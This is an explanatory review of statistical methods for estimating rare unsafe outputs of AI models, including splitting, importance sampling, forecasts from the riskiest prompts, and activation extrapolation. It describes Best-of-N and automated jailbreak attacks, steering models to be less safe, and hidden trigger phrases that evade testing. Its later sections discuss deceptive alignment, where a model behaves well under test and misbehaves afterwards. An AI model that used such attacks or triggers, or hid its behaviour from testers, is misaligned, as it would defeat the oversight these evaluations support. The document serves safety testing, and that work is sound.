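The estimated failure rate is the product of the fractions of inputs that survive each stage. If there are six stages and a tenth of the inputs survive each one, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. Each fraction is easy to measure, though their product would be very hard to measure directly.

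With *N* = 1,000, the relative variance of each fraction is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The variances of the six stages add up to 0.054, so the relative error is about √0.054, or 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million draws for the same precision. For a rate of one in a billion, splitting needs nine stages and its error grows only to 28%, while plain sampling needs roughly 1,000 times as many draws as before.

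These figures assume that the jiggled copies are as good as fresh, independent draws from above the level. If the copies never moved, the 1,000 inputs would shrink to 100 distinct ones after the first stage, ten after the second and one after the third. More jiggling fixes this, but each jiggle means running the model again. With 20 jiggles per copy, the six-stage example takes about 100,000 runs. With 1,000 jiggles, it takes five million, more than a quarter of what plain sampling needs.

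Splitting can also miss part of the unsafe region. Suppose the severity score rises gradually towards one unsafe area, while a second unsafe area fills a millionth of the input space and is surrounded by inputs with very low scores. The chance that any of the first 1,000 draws lands in the second area is 0.1%. If none does, the survivors all move towards the first area, and the estimate usually leaves out the second. The ten-dimensional cube has no such isolated area. Splitting with 1,000 inputs would take ten stages on it, with an error of about 29% under ideal sampling.

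### Testing splitting on neural networks

Webb and colleagues adapted splitting to neural networks in 2018, tracing the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission. Their main test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network was supposed to satisfy 500 properties, each covering a limited range of inputs. It is small enough for formal verification, which had already shown that it could violate 172 of the properties but not the other 328.

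Webb and colleagues ran splitting with 10,000 inputs at a time and 1,000 small random changes to each copy, and compared it with 10 billion plain draws for each property. Both methods correctly gave a failure rate of zero for all 328 properties that the network could not violate. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that the network could violate, while plain sampling gave zero for eight of them. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, and plain sampling took about three minutes.

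Where failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two methods agreed closely. Keeping a quarter or half of the inputs at each stage, instead of a tenth, made the estimates for the rarer failures less accurate. Webb and colleagues also tested image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, and the estimates matched plain sampling wherever it was feasible. Images with more pixels needed more rounds of small random changes.

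Splitting would run forever on a network that has no unsafe inputs, because the level would keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. If splitting finds a violation, an unsafe input exists, but a reported zero does not prove that there are none. They say that their method may be the wrong choice when an adversary picks the inputs, because the total probability of the unsafe inputs may be below the minimum or exactly zero.

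### Learning where an agent fails

Many tests show only whether a model failed, not how badly. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, where they tested two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The starting conditions were the shape of the track for the first agent and the angles of the body's joints for the second.

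The researchers used importance sampling and trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough training data. One humanoid agent trained for only 300,000 episodes and, once trained, fell about once in 110,000. So they trained the predictor on data from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed far more often. This assumes that the earlier versions failed in similar situations.

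Running the predictor takes far less compute than simulating an episode, so the tester draws many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and keeps each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. Uesato and colleagues prove that this choice gives the smallest error if the predictions are right. If the predictions are wrong but never zero, the estimate is still right on average, but it may take many more episodes to become accurate.

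| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, using the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, using the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians over five agents. With the predictor, the tester found a failure in 198 times fewer episodes for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid, by running the most dangerous-looking starting condition from each batch. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The reductions here are smaller, about 14 and 34 times, because an accurate estimate has to cover every common kind of failure, while a search can stop after finding one.

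This failure rate is an average over both the starting conditions and the randomness in the agent and its surroundings. To check for bias, Uesato and colleagues measured the true rates separately, using plain sampling with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. This gave the driving rate to within about 5% and the humanoid rate to within about 20%.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent to find the most reliable one. After 500,000 episodes of plain sampling, 36 of them had never failed, so the tester could only choose among those at random. Testing with the predictor led them to a version more than three times as reliable.

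Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk of some starting conditions, a limited test will often underestimate the failure rate. They argue that training the predictor on weaker agents makes this less likely, because it then usually overestimates the risk. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

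### Language models: many answers to one prompt

With a language model, a tester can also fix the prompt and estimate its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues do this by sampling answers from a deliberately less safe copy of the model. To make the copy, they take the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and add it to the activations while the model writes. The copy gives harmful answers much more often, and the weights correct for this.

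The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the copy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% less likely than the original does, that answer has a weight of about 28,500. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or by using the copy to generate only the first few tokens and the original to generate the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

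Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same five models and 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment. The less safe copies needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to give about the same estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Plain sampling used 10,000 answers per prompt, so it could not check estimates for anything much rarer. They also left out the prompts for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers, which are the ones where a tester would most need the method.

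Some of the estimates are far below the range that Angell and colleagues could check. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. Among 25 harmless rewordings by another model, the worst had an estimated chance of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. Even if the first figure is accurate, a low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues therefore also used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded prompts to predict the highest risk among the rest. This method accounts for variation in both prompts and answers, but only for prompts drawn from the same collection.

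Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead of its activations. They sample a batch of answers, adjust the weights to make the target behaviour more likely, and repeat for several hundred steps. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original and gets stronger when the importance weights become too uneven. The method needs no starting examples of the behaviour, but it needs a signal that shows which way to adjust the model.

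Yang and colleagues tested it on much rarer events than Angell and colleagues did, choosing events whose probability they could work out another way. Most of their tests estimated the probability that a particular token would appear somewhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. To get reference values, they took ordinary answers, added up the probability the model gave that token at each step until it appeared, and averaged the sums. This calculation gives the right result on average even if the token never appears, and its results were accurate to within about 1% for events as rare as one in a billion.

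With GPT-2 Small and 50-token answers, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million to within a factor of ten in 95% of repeated tests. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including the computation needed to alter the model, the method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling. For more common events, altering the model took more computation than it saved. When the event was three common words appearing in any order, with a probability of 0.7%, the method used about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling.

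All these tests used small models, with up to about 2.6 billion parameters, and events that are easy to define. A harmful answer can take many more forms than an answer containing a given word. Yang and colleagues also warn that an altered model can produce mostly a few versions of an event and miss others. The observed weights may then look fine, because the missed answers never appear in the sample.

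Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), physicists at the University of Nottingham, steer the answers differently in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They start with one answer, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours extreme scores, and repeat this many times. Then they combine and reweight samples from several strengths of steering. They tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, asking how often it writes text that is very hard to read. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generated answers were enough to study properties with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

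Plain sampling could not check such a figure. Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested Dorman and colleagues' method on events of their own choosing, a kind that Dorman and colleagues had not tried. They gave it 1.38 times the computation that their own method used. It worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the method changing one answer a little at a time, which makes isolated groups of answers hard to reach.

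Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a form of splitting to partly written answers. Suppose a model has started 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After 20 tokens, 95 look like refusals and five look as if they might comply. The method copies the five until there are 50, which share the original five's total weight of 0.05, so each has a weight of 0.001. It also cuts the apparent refusals down to 50, which share the remaining 0.95. If three of the 50 answers that might comply turn out harmful and none of the apparent refusals do, the estimate is 3 × 0.001, or 0.3%. Repeating the regrouping several times lets the method sample much rarer answers.

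All the text comes from the original model, so the method avoids the token ratios that make importance weights grow extremely large. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the tester groups the answers. Poor grouping only makes it less precise. The same samples can also be reused for a different definition of harm, while an altered model built for one definition may hardly ever produce answers that fit another.

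### Language models: many prompts

The probability that a random prompt triggers a failure is harder to estimate by splitting, because splitting relies on small changes to the input, and changing one word can change the whole meaning of a prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts splitting to text. Wu and Hilton have instead used importance sampling over random prompts to estimate how often a given token would be a model's most likely next one.

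Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary a prompt by making small changes to a list of numbers instead of editing its words directly. They start with 200 random numbers and use a fixed rule to convert them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small helper model. The nearest token to each point becomes one token of the prompt. A small change in the numbers usually changes only some of the tokens. Because the embeddings come from the helper model, the tester only needs to send prompts to the tested model and read its answers.

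The method, which the researchers call RARETRAP, uses *subset simulation*, the name that structural engineers give to a form of splitting. The tested behaviour was writing extremely long or repetitive answers. Length makes a convenient severity score, since the tester only has to count tokens. In one test, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, would use at least 20,000 tokens:

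| Stage | New prompts | Result | Estimated share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Longest tenth reached 878 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 900 | Longest tenth reached 1,719 tokens | 1% |
| 3 | 900 | Longest tenth reached 8,118 tokens | 0.1% |
| 4 | 900 | 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens | 0.034% |

The estimate of about 1 in 3,000 took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

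Eshra and colleagues always took the most probable next token from the ten open-weight models, so those estimates reflect random variation in the prompts alone. For the two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they used the providers' default random sampling, so those estimates also reflect random variation in the answers. In four settings with open models, the average estimate from five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at rates much lower than those in the comparisons.

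The prompts are strings of tokens derived from random numbers and are very different from what users type. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude. The choice of helper model also changes the prompts and therefore the estimate. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of an over-long answer was 54.5% when the model served as its own helper and 0.93% when a small Qwen model was the helper. Both estimates can be correct because the input distributions differ. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

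Most unsafe behaviour has no score as simple as length. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from examples. It passes inputs or answers through a neural network and measures how close the resulting activations are to those of known failures. (Other researchers use the tested model's own activations to guide the search.) The paper checked the learned score on images of handwritten digits with small random changes, comparing its estimates with a million plain draws per image. Its average estimate of the failure rate was almost exactly right, at 0.40%. Ordinary subset simulation with a hand-made score gave 0.96%, about 2.4 times too high. Plain sampling can easily measure rates this high, so the test showed how accurate the method is but not whether it works for much rarer failures.

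Wang and colleagues studied *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. An automated attacker succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 5% to 25% of conversations, depending on the turn. They then multiplied this rate by an assumed share of users who are attackers, such as one in 1,000, so the resulting rate over a mix of users' conversations is low mainly because of that assumption. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, and Wang and colleagues do not treat them as the true rates. When they switched to a different style of attack, the error was about 42% until they recalibrated the score on examples of the new attack.

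### Why low estimates are weaker evidence than high ones

Wang and colleagues also prove that, if none of the individual stages is biased upwards, the estimate is at most 20 times the true failure rate with 95% confidence. So if splitting gives an estimate of one in a million, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least one in 20 million. But the guarantee puts no limit on how much higher than the estimate the true rate could be, which is usually what a developer worried about safety wants to know.

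The reason applies to importance sampling too. An estimate that is right on average and never negative can't often be far too high, because frequent large overestimates would pull the average above the true rate. But it can be far too low in almost every test if an occasional huge value makes up the difference. For the chemical prompts, for example, the estimate was less than a third of the true rate in 95% of tests.

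An upper confidence bound that doesn't depend on the steering has to come from plain sampling. The tester in that example drew 5,000 prompts about other subjects and saw no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate for those prompts. That bound is 150 times the reported estimate of 4 in a million. Anyone who relies on the lower figure also relies on the tester's judgement that prompts about other subjects hardly ever fail.

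## Forecasting failures that testing has not found

Importance sampling and splitting produce failures and then correct for how they produced them. But a developer may have no failures to study, or may need to estimate the risk of a deployment thousands of times larger than any test they can run. Forecasting methods measure how close the tested inputs came to causing a failure, then extrapolate to rarer inputs by assuming that risk keeps rising in the same pattern. The forecast is accurate only if that assumption holds.

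### Fitting a line to the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, make forecasts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to it is unsafe. Measuring these probabilities shows how quickly risk rises towards the worst prompts in the sample, even if no prompt has yet produced a harmful answer. The method works like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the evaluation set.
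2. Convert each *p* into the score −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* but has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores, plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The straight line has a simple meaning if the tester writes each probability as a power of ten. Whenever prompts become ten times rarer, the exponent shrinks by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

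| Riskiest share of prompts | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% | forecast |

Without the conversion in step 2, a straight line through the same two points would give the riskiest prompt in 100,000 an elicitation probability of 100%. The tester can also use the line drawn after conversion to estimate how common prompts above a given elicitation probability are. In this example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would be above 10%.

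Extending the line further magnifies small errors in the measured points. If the riskiest prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 would be 0.27%, about one-sixth as high. Using ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are still sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the evaluation set.

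Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and record temperatures, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest of their scores follows the Gumbel type, which makes the line in step 3 nearly straight at the high end. They support this assumption with an analogy to how language models improve with more training, which they offer as intuition, not proof.

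### How the forecasts compared with larger samples

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. The researchers then calculated the probability that a model would reply to each prompt with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

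For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set. That method uses typical prompts to predict extreme ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
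| Share of prompts above a set threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 100 on average. The average error for a set of 10,000 fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.29 with 1,000.

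The direction of the error also matters for a safety decision. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time, while an unbiased method would do so about half the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the line tends to overestimate. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the method treats the riskiest as a 1-in-1,001 prompt. Its true rarity varies from sample to sample, and half the time it is rarer than 1 in 1,443. The method therefore tends to assign the scores of rarer prompts to more common ones. The paper also shows that a different rule for placing the points removes this bias but not the random error.

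A model can give the same harmful information in many wordings, so the probability of one exact sentence is a narrow measure of harm. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per prompt and checking them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. Average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because these probabilities were much higher and had less room to vary. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would exceed an elicitation probability of 50%.

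Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasts without an attacker. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no system prompt in the evaluation set made the bad option more likely than the alternative, their forecasts of that option's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The advantage was small, and answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

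Every forecast in these experiments assumed that the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, which the researchers guaranteed by splitting one pool at random. They note that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, and that they never tested a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

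### Repeated attempts at the same request

In a *Best-of-N* attack, a program makes many random variations of one harmful request, for example by changing letters and capitalisation, and the attack succeeds if any of them draws a harmful answer. After testing each harmful request only 100 times, the developer wants to predict what share of them would succeed within, say, 10,000 tries.

The share of requests that repeated tries will break depends on how much the requests differ. Suppose the average chance of success per try is 9%. If every request had this chance, 100 tries at each would break 99.99% of them. But if some requests almost always succeed and others almost never do, the resistant ones take many more tries to break.

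Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. For large *N*, the share of requests that succeed within *N* tries is then approximately

1 − *cN*^(−*a*), where *c* = Γ(*a*+*b*)/Γ(*b*).

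With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 5, the average chance per try is *a*/(*a*+*b*), or 9%. The constant *c* is about 2.18, so the formula gives 1 − 2.18/√100, or about 78%, after 100 tries and 98% after 10,000. The parameter *a* determines how quickly the success rate rises with more tries. When it is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the share of requests for which no try has worked.

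To make a forecast, the tester counts the successes for each request, finds the *a* and *b* that make those counts most likely, and extends the curve from the last measured point. If 22% of requests have no successes after 100 tries and *a* is 0.5, about 7% should still have none after 1,000. Feng and colleagues tested their method, SABER, on 159 harmful requests with three attack programs, two models and two judges, using 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's measured success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed.

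An attack's success rate on the first try was a poor guide to its success rate after many tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes worked less often on the first try than suffixes written by a trained attack model, but by 15 tries the random changes had the higher success rate. A developer who tests each request only once could misjudge which attack is the greater threat.

SABER's errors were small, but nine of its twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The forecasts extrapolated only tenfold beyond the data, and for the same requests the data came from. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted parameters describe the chosen set of requests and may change with a different set.

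*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested the law over more tries, with 10,000 for each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models. The exponent *a*, which the law treats as fixed, rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after a few hundred. A fixed exponent fitted to early tries therefore makes a model look more resistant than it is. Biroli got better forecasts by assuming that success chances follow a roughly log-normal distribution, which contains fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution does. Biroli fitted both methods to 100 variations of each request, and the log-normal fit used 300 sampled answers per variation, or about 30,000 per request. Beyond 100 variations, Biroli's forecasts of the share of requests that had not yet succeeded were off by a factor of about 1.2, and SABER's by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

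The judge that Biroli used for these figures flagged many harmless answers. People who checked a sample of the flagged answers from one model considered only 14% harmful. Repeating the analysis with a stricter judge changed the fitted numbers, but the log-normal forecasts stayed about as accurate. The result supports the shape of the curve more than any particular success rate.

The requests that never succeed in testing are the hardest to model. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every try and a long tail succeeded rarely, while a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. No single Beta distribution fitted this pattern, so the researchers added a group of requests whose chance of success is exactly zero. A Beta distribution alone implies that every request eventually succeeds, but if 15% of requests belong to the zero group, the share that succeeds can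 never exceed 85%. Because 100 failed tries are compatible with a success chance of up to about 3% per try, the data cannot show which of the requests that never succeeded are impossible, and the long-range forecast depends largely on the choice of model.

A small benchmark can also distort the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that the share of requests that survive every try falls slowly, as a power of the number of tries, if some requests are almost perfectly safe. It falls exponentially if even the hardest request has a substantial chance of succeeding. Any finite benchmark has a hardest request, so its curve must eventually fall exponentially. Biroli found that this switch came later in larger sets of requests, which suggests that the benchmark's size causes it. The switch therefore reflects the benchmark's hardest request, and there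 may be harder ones outside the benchmark.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of the same model, in which failures that are rare in the safer version are common. Angell and colleagues used such a version to draw samples for importance sampling. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) used one to build a series of models between the two versions and measured how the failure rate changes across the series.

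At each step of an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri ran Qwen 3 4B alongside a copy altered to stop it refusing requests, and took a weighted average of their logits. The mixture behaves like the original when the original has all the weight, and complies with harmful requests more often as that weight decreases. For a given prompt, once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as the original's weight increased.

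Suppose a mixture with 60% of its weight on the original complies 30% of the time, and one with 70% complies 3% of the time. Each further 10 points of weight should then divide the rate by ten, so extrapolating to 100% gives an estimate of 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. This estimate requires a few hundred answers.

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. They measured how well each method ranked the requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries above those that drew none. Their method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling. The test checked only the ranking, which is easier to get right than the rates themselves.

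Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold in other settings. The method also depends on the altered copy failing in the same way as the original. If the original complies with a request only because of a quirk that the alteration doesn't amplify, the trend across the mixtures can't be used to predict that failure.

Their method estimates how often answers to one prompt are harmful, while Jones and colleagues' line through the top ten describes how risk varies from prompt to prompt. A tester could use their method to measure elicitation probabilities efficiently, then use the line to extrapolate to prompts that nobody has tried.

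### Estimating from a model's internal activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center ask whether a tester can estimate a failure rate without finding any failing input. They chose a task simple enough to check, which was to estimate how often a particular token is the model's most probable next token on random prompts generated by a given rule.

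The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of prompt. To get reference values, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts. The estimation methods had a compute budget equal to about 65,000 runs, and the target probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. When the target probability is one in 10 million, 65,000 random prompts have less than a 1% chance of producing the target output even once, so plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero.

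One group of methods, importance sampling, searches for prompts that raise the target token's logit, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. The other, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to numbers inside the network, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token.

The simplest version of activation extrapolation measures the gap between the highest logit and the target token's logit on each input, then fits a bell curve to the gaps. If the average gap is 20 and the standard deviation is 4, the target token has the highest logit only when the gap is five standard deviations below average. The bell curve gives this a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

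A more elaborate version, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD), takes each prompt's list of activations just before the model computes its logits and splits it into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder. With 65,000 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and QLD calculates what share of them would produce the target. It can estimate very small probabilities from ordinary prompts, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be in real activations.

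Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both groups of methods beat plain sampling. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that produce the output, and for some failures this may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 unpredictable bits. Suppose a network misbehaves only when the first 40 bits of its input's SHA-256 hash are all zero. No known search for such an input beats guessing, which takes about a trillion attempts. Someone who understood the network could still treat the bits as coin flips and estimate the failure rate at 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, without seeing a failure.

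The Alignment Research Center cares most about failures that testing has not found. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes estimating the probability of such failures as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing while pursuing other aims. Such a model might misbehave only after seeing a sign that testing is over, and testers may be unable to fake that sign convincingly.

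### Better estimates and better scoring

Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, combine activation extrapolation with splitting. Activations suit splitting better than text because they are lists of numbers that can be changed by tiny amounts. The researchers fit a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve to the final activations from ordinary prompts, then draw artificial activations from it. They run splitting on these, using the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token as the severity score. The method, GA-AMLS, runs only the last step of the model at each stage and doesn't have to find a prompt.

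Parulekar and Liu tested GA-AMLS on Wu and Hilton's models and prompts. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because its search had found no prompt that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closer to the true values on average, but its estimates varied more, and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced those low estimates to a fitted distribution whose tail had the wrong shape.

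They also changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura-Saito loss*, *q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1, where *q* is the true probability and *p* the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high gives 1.4, which suits safety work, but the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A tester working with a real model doesn't have those probabilities, so the adjusted scores can overstate how well a method works if it would report zero in practice.

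The new loss stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. When it penalized both about equally, GA-AMLS beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD did best because its estimates were usually too high. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer QLD, despite its lower accuracy.

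All of these results concern a single output token, small models and prompts drawn from a known distribution. A harmful answer many sentences long has no single logit to track, and nobody can specify the distribution of prompts that users will type.

### A rare trigger that the sample lacks

A forecast can extend only the patterns that the sample contains. Suppose the prompts follow the pattern in the first table, except that one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply 90% of the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompt. If it contains none, the tester fits the same line as before and forecasts a 1.7% chance of compliance for the riskiest prompt in 100,000, when the true figure is 90%.

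Checking the forecast on a larger set may not reveal the problem. A held-out set of 10,000 prompts has an 82% chance of also missing the phrase. If it does, its riskiest prompt would probably have an elicitation probability near the forecast of 0.2%, and the forecast would appear accurate. The tester needs about 150,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the phrase, but anyone who can test that many can test 100,000 directly instead of forecasting the result.

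With many held-out sets, the tester should check the worst underestimates as well as the average error. Among 100 sets of 10,000 prompts, about 18 would contain the trigger phrase, and the forecasts for those sets would be about 400 times too low. These misses would add only about 0.5 orders of magnitude to the average error, which is small next to the 1.7 that Jones and colleagues reported. Counting large underestimates separately would make the trigger obvious.

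Splitting a pool of prompts at random, then fitting a forecast to one part and checking it on the other, makes the forecast look better than it would on new kinds of prompt. Angell and colleagues split their reworded prompts this way. Each of the 309 original requests had 25 versions, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. Their check shows that the forecast works for new wordings of requests it was fitted to. Holding out whole requests, or whole styles of attack, would be a harder and more informative test.

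On prompts from real users, forecasts of this kind have been too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. One of the worse forecasts, which extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, was about 60 times too low. The eleven results are not independent, because the prompts came from the same collection. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. Their prompts came from one model following one set of instructions for each substance, and were probably more alike than prompts typed by thousands of users.

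Schwarzer and Niekum divide forecasting errors into three parts. The first is random and affects every model alike. The second arises when the highest scores rise faster or slower than a straight line. The third arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare, risky kind of input, and it can only make the forecast too low. They argue that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed.

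They therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The researchers trained the model to make forecasts from small sets match the results on large ones, while blocking changes that would achieve this by raising the risk. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid, 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, and the error fell by a factor of 14.

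The training sets in both experiments included the rare kind of input, so training could lower the model's risk on it. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on new examples of the kinds of input used in training. A trigger the developer has never thought of would be missing from both the training set and the evaluation set.

Activation extrapolation has the same weakness in a less obvious form. A network that computes a hash does so for every input, so ordinary prompts show how the bits vary. But a network could contain a detector whose output stays at zero until one particular phrase appears. If the output is zero on all 65,000 sampled prompts, the distribution fitted to it is constant at zero, and the method predicts that the detector will never switch on.

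The detector would still be present in the network's weights, so a method that works from the weights could in principle account for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been working toward such methods. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes a conjecture that an algorithm exploiting a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a first demonstration. The algorithm starts with an approximate description of the input distribution and calculates, layer by layer, how the network transforms it, without running the network on any particular input.

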